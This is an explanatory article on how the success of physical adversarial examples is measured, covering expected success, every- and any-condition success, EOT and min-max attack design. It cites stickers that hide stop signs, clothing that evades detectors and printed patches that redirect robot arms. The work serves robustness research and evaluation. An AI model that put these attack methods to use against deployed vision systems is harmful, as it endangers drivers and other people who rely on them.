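# Measuring the success of physical adversarial examples: average, worst-case and quantile measures

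## Printed and filmed adversarial examples and how one attempt is scored

A physical adversarial example is a printed or manufactured object designed to make a computer vision system err when a camera photographs or films it. Researchers have made them as stickers for traffic signs, patterned clothing, spectacle frames and 3D-printed objects. The same design may work in one photograph and fail in the next, because its effect varies with the angle, distance, light, printer and camera. Any single success figure therefore summarises many conditions, and an average, a worst case and a quantile can differ considerably for the same sticker. Each is calculated from the scores of individual attempts, where an attempt is one object tested in one condition on one system.

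The systems attacked are mostly two kinds of neural network. An image classifier takes a picture and gives it one label, such as "banana". An object detector takes a picture of a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

### From a digital design to the model's input

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, describe an adversarial example as an input that a person can hardly tell apart from an ordinary one but that the system classifies wrongly. They call the images their methods produce "adversarial images", even though none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. This matters for measurement because an image can be called adversarial without being misclassified.

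Later work dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. An adversarial patch is a small, often garish pattern that the attacker prints and places in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker added to the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. Usually the attacker designs the patch once, attaches it to something, and cannot adjust it afterwards, whatever else changes. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this threat model.

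*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has produced them, from physical attacks, which act on the object or the lens before that. A physical attack designed on a computer therefore has to be produced in the real world and captured by a camera before it can be scored. Kurakin and colleagues used a simple procedure. They printed their images on an office printer with QR codes in the corners of the sheet, photographed the sheet with a phone, used the codes to straighten the photograph, cut out each image, resized it to its original dimensions and ran the classifier. They treat the steps from printing to resizing as one "photo transformation". They discarded a photograph when the software could not find all four codes, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the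 images, so even in this simple set-up some attempts never received a score.

Each step changes the pattern. Printers have a limited range of colours and reproduce even those inaccurately, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) show in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* with a photograph of a printout beside the original file. With 3D printing the error also varies between prints, so two copies of one design are, strictly, different objects. Whoever places the object may set it slightly crooked. Viewing it at an angle compresses the pattern, distance reduces the number of pixels it covers, and the camera adds blur and noise. Finally, the software scales the image to the network's input size. For the traffic-sign detector that Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, that size is 640 by 640 pixels, and a sign 30 metres away occupies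 very little of it.

A *condition* is one setting of all this: viewpoint, distance, lighting, printing and camera.

### Transformations, their probabilities and the EOT objective

An attacker imitates physical conditions during optimisation with *transformations*, because they cannot print and photograph a new sticker at each of several thousand steps. Transformations are mathematical operations on an image or a surface texture, such as rotating it, darkening it, shifting its colours or rendering it from another side. A *transformation family* is the set of transformations considered, and a *transformation distribution* is a family with a probability for each member.

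Papers tend to specify the family and the distribution in one line, which makes the difference easy to miss. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, list the ranges they used to design 3D-printed objects, including any rotation, brightness multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0, and each colour channel multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3. Those ranges define the family. The distribution comes from a further decision to draw values uniformly from them. Jia and colleagues varied the sign's width from 1% to 50% of the picture's width, and drew from the range below 10% one time in five. If they had drawn from it half the time, the distribution and any average over it would have changed, but the family and its worst case would have stayed the same, because neither depends on the probabilities.

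Researchers often don't state what distribution their real photographs were drawn from. Athalye and colleagues took theirs while walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so they decline to call the viewpoints random.

The standard way to design an object that survives many conditions is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. For an original object $x$, the attacker looks for an altered version $x'$ that solves

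$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the transformation distribution, $t$ is one transformation drawn from it, and $P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the attacker wants. The function $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. The formula averages, over the distribution, the logarithm of the target label's probability minus a penalty for visible change. In practice, the computer draws a small batch of transformations at each step and adjusts the object to raise the batch's average. Brown and colleagues use a variant for patches that also averages over background pictures and positions in the picture. Its basic form has no penalty, since a patch need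 not look like anything in particular.

### The success indicator

The *success indicator* $S(x', t)$ equals 1 if the attack achieves its stated goal when the system receives $t(x')$, and 0 otherwise. For a real photograph, the condition at capture replaces $t$. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition is in specifying the goal.

| Goal | $S(x', t) = 1$ when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | the system outputs the particular wrong label that the attacker chose | a 40 km/h sign comes out as 60 km/h |
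| Untargeted misclassification | the system outputs any label other than the true one | a 40 km/h sign comes out as any other sign |
| Disappearance | the detector returns no valid box for the object | a stop sign goes undetected |

For a classifier, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so on the same photographs the untargeted rate is at least as high. Athalye and colleagues designed a baseball to pass as an espresso. The classifier labelled 59% of 100 photographs "espresso", 31% as something else that was wrong, and 10% correctly, so the targeted success rate was 59% and the untargeted rate was 90%. When their turtle, designed to pass as a rifle, failed to do so, the most common label was "revolver". That label scores 0 on the targeted goal, but I suspect most defenders would still find it worrying.

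Untargeted errors and disappearances also happen without an attack, since a detector may misread or miss a distant sign at dusk. To account for this, Jia and colleagues measure misclassification only on frames in which the detector gets the original sign right. For hiding, they count every frame, but score a success only if the original sign would have passed the detection threshold and the altered one does not. A frame in which the detector would also miss the original sign is therefore excluded from the misclassification rate but counts as a failure in the hiding rate.

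Disappearance needs the most care to score, because "no valid box" depends on thresholds. Jia and colleagues treat a sign as hidden when its score falls below 0.25, while Eykholt and colleagues set their detector to discard only boxes that score below 0.1. A sign with a score of 0.2 has therefore disappeared only under Jia and colleagues' rule.

The score also depends on where the predicted box falls. Detection research usually compares a predicted box with the true one by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and accepts a match at 0.5 or more. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that this rule makes attacks look far more successful than they are. A box around only the upper half of a pedestrian may fall below 0.5 and count as a miss, yet a car would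 still brake for it. They score a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. That seems right for braking, but they then count a whole image as a success if any one pedestrian in it is hidden, which loosens the rule again because a patch has more chances to succeed on a crowded street.

Some attacks aim to create a detection instead of removing one. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, counts a "fooling event" when the detector returns a box with a confidence above 0.30 that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. The IoU threshold is low because patches sometimes produce scattered small boxes.

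### Design objective, reported measure and real outcome

People often speak of an attack's "success" without saying whether they mean the quantity the attacker optimised, the figure in the results table, or what happened to the real object in front of the real system. The stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues shows how much these can differ. They optimised the attack to lower the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box the detector proposed, averaged over sampled views. They reported the share of video frames in which the detector failed to find the sign, which was 72.5% for a printed poster outdoors. We can't tell from either measure whether a car would have stopped, since a car gets many frames and may need to detect the sign in only a few of them.

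The design objective and the reported measure can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose one design gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.4 under every transformation, while some other label gets 0.5. It never succeeds, and its average log-probability is about −0.92. A second design gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 under 80% of transformations and 0.001 under the remaining 20%. It succeeds 80% of the time, but its average log-probability is about −1.39. Leaving the visual penalty aside, the EOT objective is higher for the design that never succeeds. This example is contrived, but the reversal has a general cause, which is that the logarithm penalises a wide miss far more than a near miss, while the success indicator scores both as 0.

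A reported measure can also fail to reflect the outcome. Many patch studies report the fall in *mean average precision*, a standard accuracy score for detectors. This score penalises spurious boxes as well as missed objects. Cao and colleagues show images in which a patch reduces it nearly to zero by splitting one pedestrian's box into several, although the detector misses nobody completely.

Studies also differ in how they combine attempts. *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, collects 20 attack photographs per person and counts the attack on that person as successful if at least one photograph causes a misidentification. If each photograph had an independent 5% chance of working, this rule would give a success rate of about 64%. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises frame-based success rates as a poor basis for comparing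 patches, and instead averages the highest detection score from each frame. This average reflects near misses but ignores the threshold at which a real system would act.

Tests of whole systems measure something closer to the final outcome. Jia and colleagues drove a 2021 car past an altered 40 km/h sign. The car shows a speed limit on its screen only after it has passed the sign, so each pass gives one result, however many frames the camera took. The correct limit did not appear. Recent studies of robot arms score whether a task was completed. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), the arm was instructed to pick up a toy bee, and the attack succeeded if a printed patch on the wall led it to pick up a watch instead. This happened in 8 of 15 trials. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action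 Models in Robotics* (2026) measures how often the robot still completed its own task. A printed patch cut the completion rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. In both studies one attempt is a whole run of the robot, so their success rates can't be compared with rates per frame.

### Two stickers with the same average

After scoring each attempt, researchers often group attempts made under similar conditions into *condition bins* and compute a success rate for each bin. Jia and colleagues, for example, divided their films by distance and angle and computed each bin's rate from more than 200 frames.

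In an invented example, two stickers, A and B, are both meant to hide a stop sign from a detector. A tester tries each sticker in five condition bins, and a camera is equally likely to view the sign in any of the five.

| Condition bin | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |

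Sticker A works slightly more than half the time, wherever the camera is. Sticker B almost always works in three of the bins and almost never in the other two. A defender who saw only the bottom row would have to treat the two stickers as equally dangerous, even though one may be a greater threat.

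## Expected success as an average over conditions

Stickers A and B have the same average of 0.60 only because the example assumed that a camera was equally likely to view the sign in each of the five bins. With other probabilities, B's average would generally change, while A's would still be 0.60. An average success rate depends on both the attack and the distribution of conditions, but many averages are published without specifying the distribution.

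### The expected success rate and adversariality

The *expected success rate* of an adversarial object $x'$ is the mean of its success indicator over a stated transformation distribution $T$:

$$R_T(x') = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[S(x', t)\big] = \Pr_{t \sim T}\big[S(x', t) = 1\big]$$

The mean equals a probability because $S$ is always 0 or 1. For a real object, a distribution over physical conditions takes the place of $T$. When a tester has grouped the conditions into bins, the same quantity is

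$$R = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the success rate in bin $k$ and $w_k$ is the probability that a camera views the object in that bin. The weights sum to 1.

Athalye and colleagues defined this quantity for targeted attacks and called it *adversariality*. Their function $C(x, y)$ equals 1 when the classifier gives image $x$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. Adversariality is $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[C(t(x'), y_{\text{adv}})]$, where $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's target label. Since $C(t(x'), y_{\text{adv}})$ is the success indicator for a targeted attack, adversariality equals $R_T(x')$. EOT instead optimises the average log-probability of that label. To estimate adversariality, they drew many transformations from $T$ and counted the successes.

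### The 2018 experiments

Inception v3, the classifier they attacked, is old, so their percentages are more useful now as a lesson in measurement than as an estimate of current risk.

The first experiment used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Athalye and colleagues picked a wrong label at random for each photograph and altered the photograph to produce that label. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, and small changes in brightness. Mean adversariality was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across the images.

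The unaltered photographs received the attacker's label only 0.01% of the time, so almost all of the 96.4% is due to the attack. An untargeted success rate would need more careful interpretation, because the classifier mislabelled 30.0% of the unaltered photographs under the same transformations. It mislabelled 99.1% of the altered ones. Yuan and Zhang define *attack gain* as the failure rate with the adversarial object minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions, which here is 69.1 points.

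The second experiment was also simulated but used three-dimensional objects. Athalye and colleagues assigned 20 random target labels to each of ten digital models, including a turtle, a taxi and a teddy bear, which made 200 designs. They rendered each design in 100 random poses. Mean adversariality was 83.4%, the standard deviation was 21.7 points, and the histogram had a long left tail.

That standard deviation measures how much the designs' average scores over poses differ from each other, not how much one design varies from pose to pose. A design cannot score above 100%, which is less than one standard deviation above the mean, so some designs must have scored far below 83.4%. The researchers also tried four strengths of the visual penalty for each design, looking for one that kept adversariality above 90% on a separate set of 100 transformations. The final mean of 83.4% suggests that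 a fair number of designs never reached that threshold. Quantiles across objects would show these weak designs directly, whereas the mean blends them with the strong ones.

In the third experiment, they printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. It gave the baseball its target label in 59%. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

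Unlike the simulated percentages, these two come from viewpoints that were not drawn at random from any distribution, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. So 82% is the exact success rate in those 100 photographs, but it is not an estimate of $R_T$ for any stated $T$. The photographers' habits determined the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that most of the 18 failures showed the turtle's underside. Someone photographing it on a shelf would then get a higher figure, and someone turning it over in their hands would get a lower one. A margin of error wouldn't help, because it describes chance variation in random draws from a known population, and no population was specified here. The photographs do establish the main claim made in 2018, that a printed object can fool a classifier from many sides, because that claim doesn't depend on the weights.

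Later physical tests can make clear what they average over with little extra effort. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed a person in patterned clothes turning in circles and took frames at even intervals. If the person turns steadily, every viewing angle gets roughly equal weight. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96.06% of frames, averaged over two actors. Because readers know how the angles are weighted, they can question the weighting. For instance, a driver sees a pedestrian crossing the road mostly from the side, so equal weights may not suit a car.

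### Averaging over three-dimensional pose

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, turned the average into a named metric, *mean Attack Success over Transformations* (mAST):

$$\text{mAST} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{1}{b - a} \int_{a}^{b} q_j(\phi)\, d\phi \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of target labels, and $\phi$ is one pose parameter, such as an angle, that runs from $a$ to $b$ in the test. The rate $q_j(\phi)$, unlike the 0-or-1 indicator $S$, is the share of test images in which a patch designed for label $j$ succeeds at pose $\phi$. The integral weights all poses in the range equally and the sum weights all labels equally, so mAST is the expected success rate when the pose and the label are each drawn uniformly at random.

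Lennon and colleagues simulated the tests, using a program to insert each patch into photographs as it would look after a rotation or a change of distance. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, a ResNet-50. They chose 15 target labels, five each that had proved easy, moderately hard and hard to produce in early trials. They varied yaw (turning the patch left or right, away from the camera), roll (rotating it in its own plane) and distance. For each parameter, they designed patches on training ranges of different widths, then tested all of them over one wide range, with 320 images at every step. The table gives mAST for the narrowest and widest training ranges.

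| Parameter | Training range | Easy labels | Middling labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 0° only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | 0° only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 7 m only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4–10 m | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Training on a wider range raised the average in every row pair, though for hard labels the gain was often negligible. Whatever the training range, success fell steeply at about 60° of yaw and was zero by 70° in almost every case, presumably because a flat patch looks too compressed at such steep angles to work.

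This cutoff makes mAST for yaw depend heavily on $a$ and $b$. The tests covered 180° of yaw, and the best patches averaged 0.52. Averaging over only the 140° in which the patches work at all would raise that to about 0.67 (0.52 × 180/140). Both ranges are valid, so two laboratories could report "mAST over yaw" for identical patches and differ by this much.

The average over labels raises a different problem, because the attacker usually picks the label. Patches trained on ±60° of yaw average about 0.35 across all 15 labels, which is the expected success for an attacker who picks a label at random. An attacker who picks an easy label gets 0.52. Lennon and colleagues make this difference visible by reporting the three groups separately, and they state that their method considers only average-case performance.

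### When the design range and the test range differ

An attacker chooses a pattern before knowing exactly how it will appear on camera. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of designing patches for a narrower range of transformations than they meet at test time. Patches designed for a wide range of in-plane rotations had a lower peak success rate but a higher average than patches designed for a narrow one.

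The roll experiments by Lennon and colleagues show how large this trade-off can be. For middling labels, patches designed without rotation succeeded almost 100% of the time when upright but failed as soon as they were rotated. Patches designed for all rotations succeeded about 40% to 80% of the time at every angle, and scored much higher on mAST, 0.49 to 0.06. But a camera fixed to a car nearly always sees a roadside sign upright, so the lower-scoring patches are more dangerous there. The two kinds of patch are close to real versions of stickers B and A.

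A change of test distribution can also reverse a ranking outright. Fendley and colleagues designed some patches at random positions in the picture and others at the positions that mattered least to the classifier's original label. For the 15 target labels of middling difficulty, the average success rates were:

| Patch designed at | Tested at random positions | Tested at least important positions |
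|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least important positions | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Neither design is better in general, because their expected success rates cannot be compared without specifying where the patches will appear.

More recent evidence suggests that the kind of variation matters as well as its range. Yuan and Zhang designed patches with EOT ranges of several strengths and tested them in reconstructions of real scenes. Patches designed without EOT almost never worked away from the original view. Strong EOT widened the set of views in which they worked, but even stronger EOT brought no consistent gain. Most of the benefit came from geometric transformations such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches designed only against blur, noise and compression had a success rate near zero in most conditions, because the tests changed the viewpoint.

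### How much the weights can move the figure

Suppose the road layout means that a camera views the stop sign in bins 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Sticker B's expected success rate becomes

$$0.4(1.00) + 0.4(1.00) + 0.1(0.95) + 0.05(0.05) + 0.05(0.00) = 0.8975$$

When the order of the probabilities is reversed, B's average falls to 0.215, while A's stays at 0.60, as it would under any weights. B's average is always close to the total probability of the first three bins, so B is the more effective sticker wherever a camera spends more than about 60% of its time in those bins. Only the probabilities change between these calculations, not the stickers or the detector.

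Real data show a smaller version of the same effect. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches in seven scenes and divided the photographs into eight bins by distance and angle. Success rates in the bins ranged from 0.19% to 66.89%. The success rate over all the photographs was 45.26%, while the plain mean of the eight bin rates is 39.31%. The two figures differ by about six points because the first gives more weight to bins with more photographs.

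Reliability engineers, who have dealt with this problem for decades, call the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use its *operational profile*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) defines a classifier's probability of misclassification as an integral over all inputs, which weights each misclassified input by its probability under the profile. This integral has the same form as adversariality, but it describes the defender's system in use instead of the attacker's design conditions.

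Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that two users of the same program can face different probabilities of failure because one encounters the inputs that cause failures more often. In Zhao's example, removing 100 software faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, the threat a sticker poses to a particular car depends on how often the car's camera occupies the viewpoints at which the sticker works, so the number of those viewpoints is a poor measure on its own.

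The weights can be chosen after the test. A tester can photograph rare or suspicious conditions more often than they occur on the road, then reweight the results to match the road. Zhao notes that this can give an unbiased estimate under the stated sampling assumptions. With bins, reweighting only means replacing the $w_k$. It cannot supply the success rate of an untested bin. It also assumes that each bin's rate stays the same, which fails if the new traffic falls mostly near one edge of a wide bin.

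### The case for and against the average

The average is the probability that the attack succeeds the next time a camera meets the object, if the condition comes from this distribution. If 1,000 cars pass a sign and each has a 60% chance of misreading it, the expected number of misreadings is 600, whether or not the cars' errors are related. The average is therefore the right summary when harm is proportional to the number of failures. For example, if each misreading delays a delivery company by the same small amount, the company can ignore how failures are spread over conditions, provided its weights are right.

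The average also takes relatively few tests to estimate. The tester draws conditions from the distribution and counts how often the attack succeeds. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of independent draws, even if the distribution includes many kinds of variation. An exhaustive search over angle, distance, light and camera would need far more tests.

Its third advantage, fair comparison of two attacks, holds only if both faced the same distribution of conditions, and across papers they usually haven't. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) concludes that differences in lighting, distance, angle and background make fair comparison difficult even when studies use the same metric. *PADetBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark for attacks on detectors, finds that weather, distance and camera angle easily sway the results, and calls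 for strict alignment of conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* aligns them physically by displaying each patch on a screen in front of the same cardboard figures, at distances from 2 to 9 metres and over fixed ranges of angle, so that only the patch changes. The comparison is fair for that laboratory's conditions, but the mix of distances there isn't necessarily typical of a street.

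The more serious objection is that successes in some conditions offset failures in others. This can hide a change as well as a pattern. If an update to the detector cut sticker B's success rate by 0.3 in bin 1 and raised it by 0.3 in bin 4, the equally weighted average would still be 0.60, and the defender might conclude that the update had done nothing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives an AI evaluation example in which the net change in scores was less than one percentage point, while individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. The lost detail matters when harm isn't proportional to the number of failures. A car may still stop if it misses a sign in 60% of frames scattered along its approach, but it probably won't if it misses the sign in every frame over the last 60% of the approach.

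Researchers still report single averages. *VIPA* (2026), a study of attacks that project a pattern onto an object, defines its "Overall Success Rate" as an equally weighted mean over viewpoints and classifiers. A defender normally runs one classifier, so a mean over several may not describe any defender's system. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on patches around the edges of traffic signs, reports a success rate of close to 80% when the attacker knows the classifier. It also shows that the rate falls with distance, which matters more than the single figure to a driver who must brake early.

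### What a report of an average should state

A report should at least describe the distribution, meaning which conditions the test covered, over what ranges, and with what probabilities. If the testers took photographs without a sampling plan, they should say so, as Athalye and colleagues did, and describe how they moved the camera. The report should also state everything else it averaged over. A figure such as 83.4% could be a mean over poses, objects, target labels, classifiers or several of these, and the attacker may control some of them. The report should also define success and, for untargeted errors and disappearances, give the model's failure rate without the attack.

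The most useful addition is the success rate and number of attempts in each bin, because readers can then apply their own weights. Reporting these takes almost no extra work, since the testers already have the data. Similar omissions are common well beyond physical attacks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked more than 100,000 published AI benchmark results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

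Often nobody knows the true probabilities, for example because no one has recorded how cars approach the junction where the sign stands. Zhao suggests using a set or range of plausible profiles in such cases. For the two stickers, a tester who considered both orderings of the weights plausible would report 0.60 for A and a range of 0.215 to 0.8975 for B. B's range is so wide that the defender's next step should be to measure how cars approach the sign.

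## Two meanings of worst-case success

When nobody knows how often a camera sees the sign in each condition, a tester can still report the sticker's lowest or highest success rate across conditions. Researchers use "worst case" for both. The lowest rate is the worst case for an attacker, and the highest is the worst case for a defender. The same sticker can have a lowest rate of 0 and a highest rate of 1.

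### Every-condition and any-condition success

For an object $x'$ and a transformation family $F$, *every-condition success* is the minimum of the success indicator over the family, and *any-condition success* is the maximum:

$$S_{\text{every}}(x') = \min_{t \in F} S(x', t), \qquad S_{\text{any}}(x') = \max_{t \in F} S(x', t)$$

A single failure in the family makes $S_{\text{every}}$ equal to 0, and a single success makes $S_{\text{any}}$ equal to 1. The expected success rate lies between the two for any distribution over $F$.

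For stickers A and B, the same idea can be applied to the success rates of the five condition bins.

| Sticker | Lowest bin rate | Average | Highest bin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An attacker who needs a reasonable chance from every approach would choose A, and one who can wait for the right moment would choose B. A defender who expects a patient attacker should treat B as the greater threat.

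But each bin rate is an average over photographs, and the result changes if the tester takes the minimum and maximum over single photographs instead. Suppose that photographs succeed independently at their bin's rate. With one photograph per bin, sticker A succeeds in all five about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$) and in at least one about 99% of the time. With 20 per bin, it is almost certain to fail at least once and to succeed at least once. Its every-condition success is then 0 and its any-condition success is 1, the same as for sticker B, so these measures no longer distinguish the two stickers.

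Almost any attack that sometimes works will reach these values if the tester takes enough photographs. A report therefore has to specify what the minimum or maximum was taken over. The palmprint study counts an attack as successful if it works in at least one of 20 photographs. This is any-condition success over photographs, which is much easier to achieve than a high success rate in some bin.

### One object for all conditions, or a new one for each

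An attacker who could see the condition first and then design a sticker for it would have an easier task than one who must commit to a single sticker:

$$\max_{x'} \min_{t \in F} S(x', t) \;\le\; \min_{t \in F} \max_{x'} S(x', t)$$

The left side is the best every-condition success that one fixed object can achieve. The right side is the best every-condition success when the attacker may use a different object in each condition. The right side can't be smaller, because the attacker can still use the same object every time, but it can be larger. If one design works only in daylight, another works only under street lamps, and no design works in both, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

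The same gap appears in the rotation experiments by Lennon and colleagues. For target labels of medium difficulty, an attacker who knew the angle in advance could have done better than the patches designed for all rotations by taking a patch designed for upright viewing and turning it to cancel the rotation. A results table that uses a newly designed patch in each row therefore can't show how well one printed patch would do across all the rows.

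The order makes no difference to the best any-condition success, because the attacker wants the maximum over both the object and the condition.

### An attack designed for its hardest condition

The EOT objective of Athalye and colleagues is an average, so a design can score well on it while failing badly in one difficult condition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, replaced the average with something close to a worst case. For an image $x_0$ and $K$ categories of transformation, they look for a small change $\delta$ that solves

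$$\min_{\delta} \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p_i}\big[f(t(x_0 + \delta))\big] \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \Big\| w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K} \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is a loss that is low when the attack works well, $p_i$ is the distribution within category $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. If every weight is fixed at $1/K$, the formula is EOT without its penalty for visible change. If the weights can vary and there is no last term, the maximisation puts all the weight on the category where the attack does worst. This made the optimisation unstable, so the last term pulls the weights back towards equality, more strongly for larger $\gamma$.

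The computer alternates between adjusting $\delta$ to lower the weighted loss and shifting weight towards the categories where the loss is still high. Within a category the loss remains an average, so the method targets the hardest category rather than the hardest single transformation. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use a related method for 3D-printed shapes and call it "maxima over transformation". The name is easy to misread. It refers to the attacker's worst case, because the maximum is of the attacker's loss.

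Wang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, without printing any images. They altered each photograph slightly, made six versions of the result, and counted an every-condition success only if the classifier got all six wrong. The table gives the success rates for model A, one of the four classifiers they attacked.

| Version of the image | Average-based design | Min-max design |
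|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.20% | 87.86% |
| Flipped horizontally | 78.07% | 81.95% |
| Flipped vertically | 85.25% | 86.39% |
| Brightness changed | 88.48% | 86.48% |
| Gamma (tone curve) changed | 89.34% | 88.01% |
| Cropped | 79.97% | 83.22% |
| Mean of the six | 85.05% | 85.65% |
| All six at once | 55.88% | 60.03% |

The min-max design scored one or two points lower on the three easiest versions and one to four points higher on the others. The mean hardly changed, but every-condition success rose by 4.15 points. The study's headline improvement of 9.39% for transformations is relative, and the absolute gain averaged over the four classifiers was 5.7 percentage points.

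### What separate success rates leave open

Nobody could have calculated the 55.88% from the six rates above it. Under the average-based design, the attack failed on 10.80% of the unchanged images, 21.93% of the horizontally flipped ones, and so on, and the six failure rates add up to 89.69%. If no image failed in more than one version, 89.69% of images would contain a failure, and every-condition success would be only 10.3%. At the other extreme, all the failures could fall within the same 21.93% of images, and every-condition success would be 78.1%. For success rates $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the general bounds are

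$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} (1 - s_i)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{success in all } K) \;\le\; \min_i s_i$$

If the versions had failed independently, multiplying the six rates would give about 38%. The measured figure is much higher because an attack that fails on one version of an image tends to fail on others too. The 44.12% of images with any failure averaged about two failures each (0.8969/0.4412).

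The mean determines the total number of failures but not how they are distributed among images. Min-max design reduced the total only slightly, from 0.897 to 0.861 failures per image, but it also concentrated the failures in fewer images, 39.97% instead of 44.12%. If the number of failures per affected image had stayed the same, every-condition success would have reached only about 57.7%, so more than half of the improvement came from concentrating the failures.

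Wang and colleagues tested a single change applied to a group of unrelated photographs. For a classifier called GoogLeNet and the average-based design, the mean success rate with groups of two was 85.02%, and both photographs fooled the classifier in 72.48% of groups. With groups of ten, the mean success rate was 59.01%, and all ten photographs fooled the classifier in 0.40% of groups. The joint success rates are close to the 72.3% and 0.5% that independence would predict, so multiplying the individual rates works well here. It fails for six versions of one photograph because they share whatever makes that photograph hard to attack. The ten-photograph result also shows how quickly an "all of them" measure falls towards 0, even when most individual attempts succeed.

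In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that had been trained to resist adversarial examples, using seven versions of each image. On CIFAR-10, min-max design raised every-condition success from 25.98% to 30.54%, while the mean fell from 55.33% to 52.20%. Six of the seven separate rates fell, and the seventh rose by only 0.01 percentage points. Judged by those rates alone, the min-max attack would look worse, although it succeeded on all seven versions for more of the images.

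Most of the loss in the mean was avoidable. Bui and colleagues' own method, which concentrates on the versions of the current image that do not yet fool the classifier, reached 31.10% every-condition success with a mean of 55.26%. To report every-condition success, a tester has to record which conditions each object failed in, because tables of separate rates omit that information.

### When the transformation is itself the attack

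Some tests of any-condition success use no crafted object. The tester takes an ordinary picture $x$ and searches the family $F$ for a transformation $t$ that makes the classifier wrong, so the quantity of interest is $\max_{t \in F} S(x, t)$.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used a family of transformations made up of rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height. The researchers chose the transformation in several ways, the most thorough of which was to try all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. An ordinary classifier made the following errors on CIFAR-10.

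| How the transformation was chosen | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| No transformation | 7.38% |
| One at random | 39.07% |
| 200 steps of gradient-based search | 37.31% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 79.87% |
| Worst of the 775 on the grid | 97.20% |

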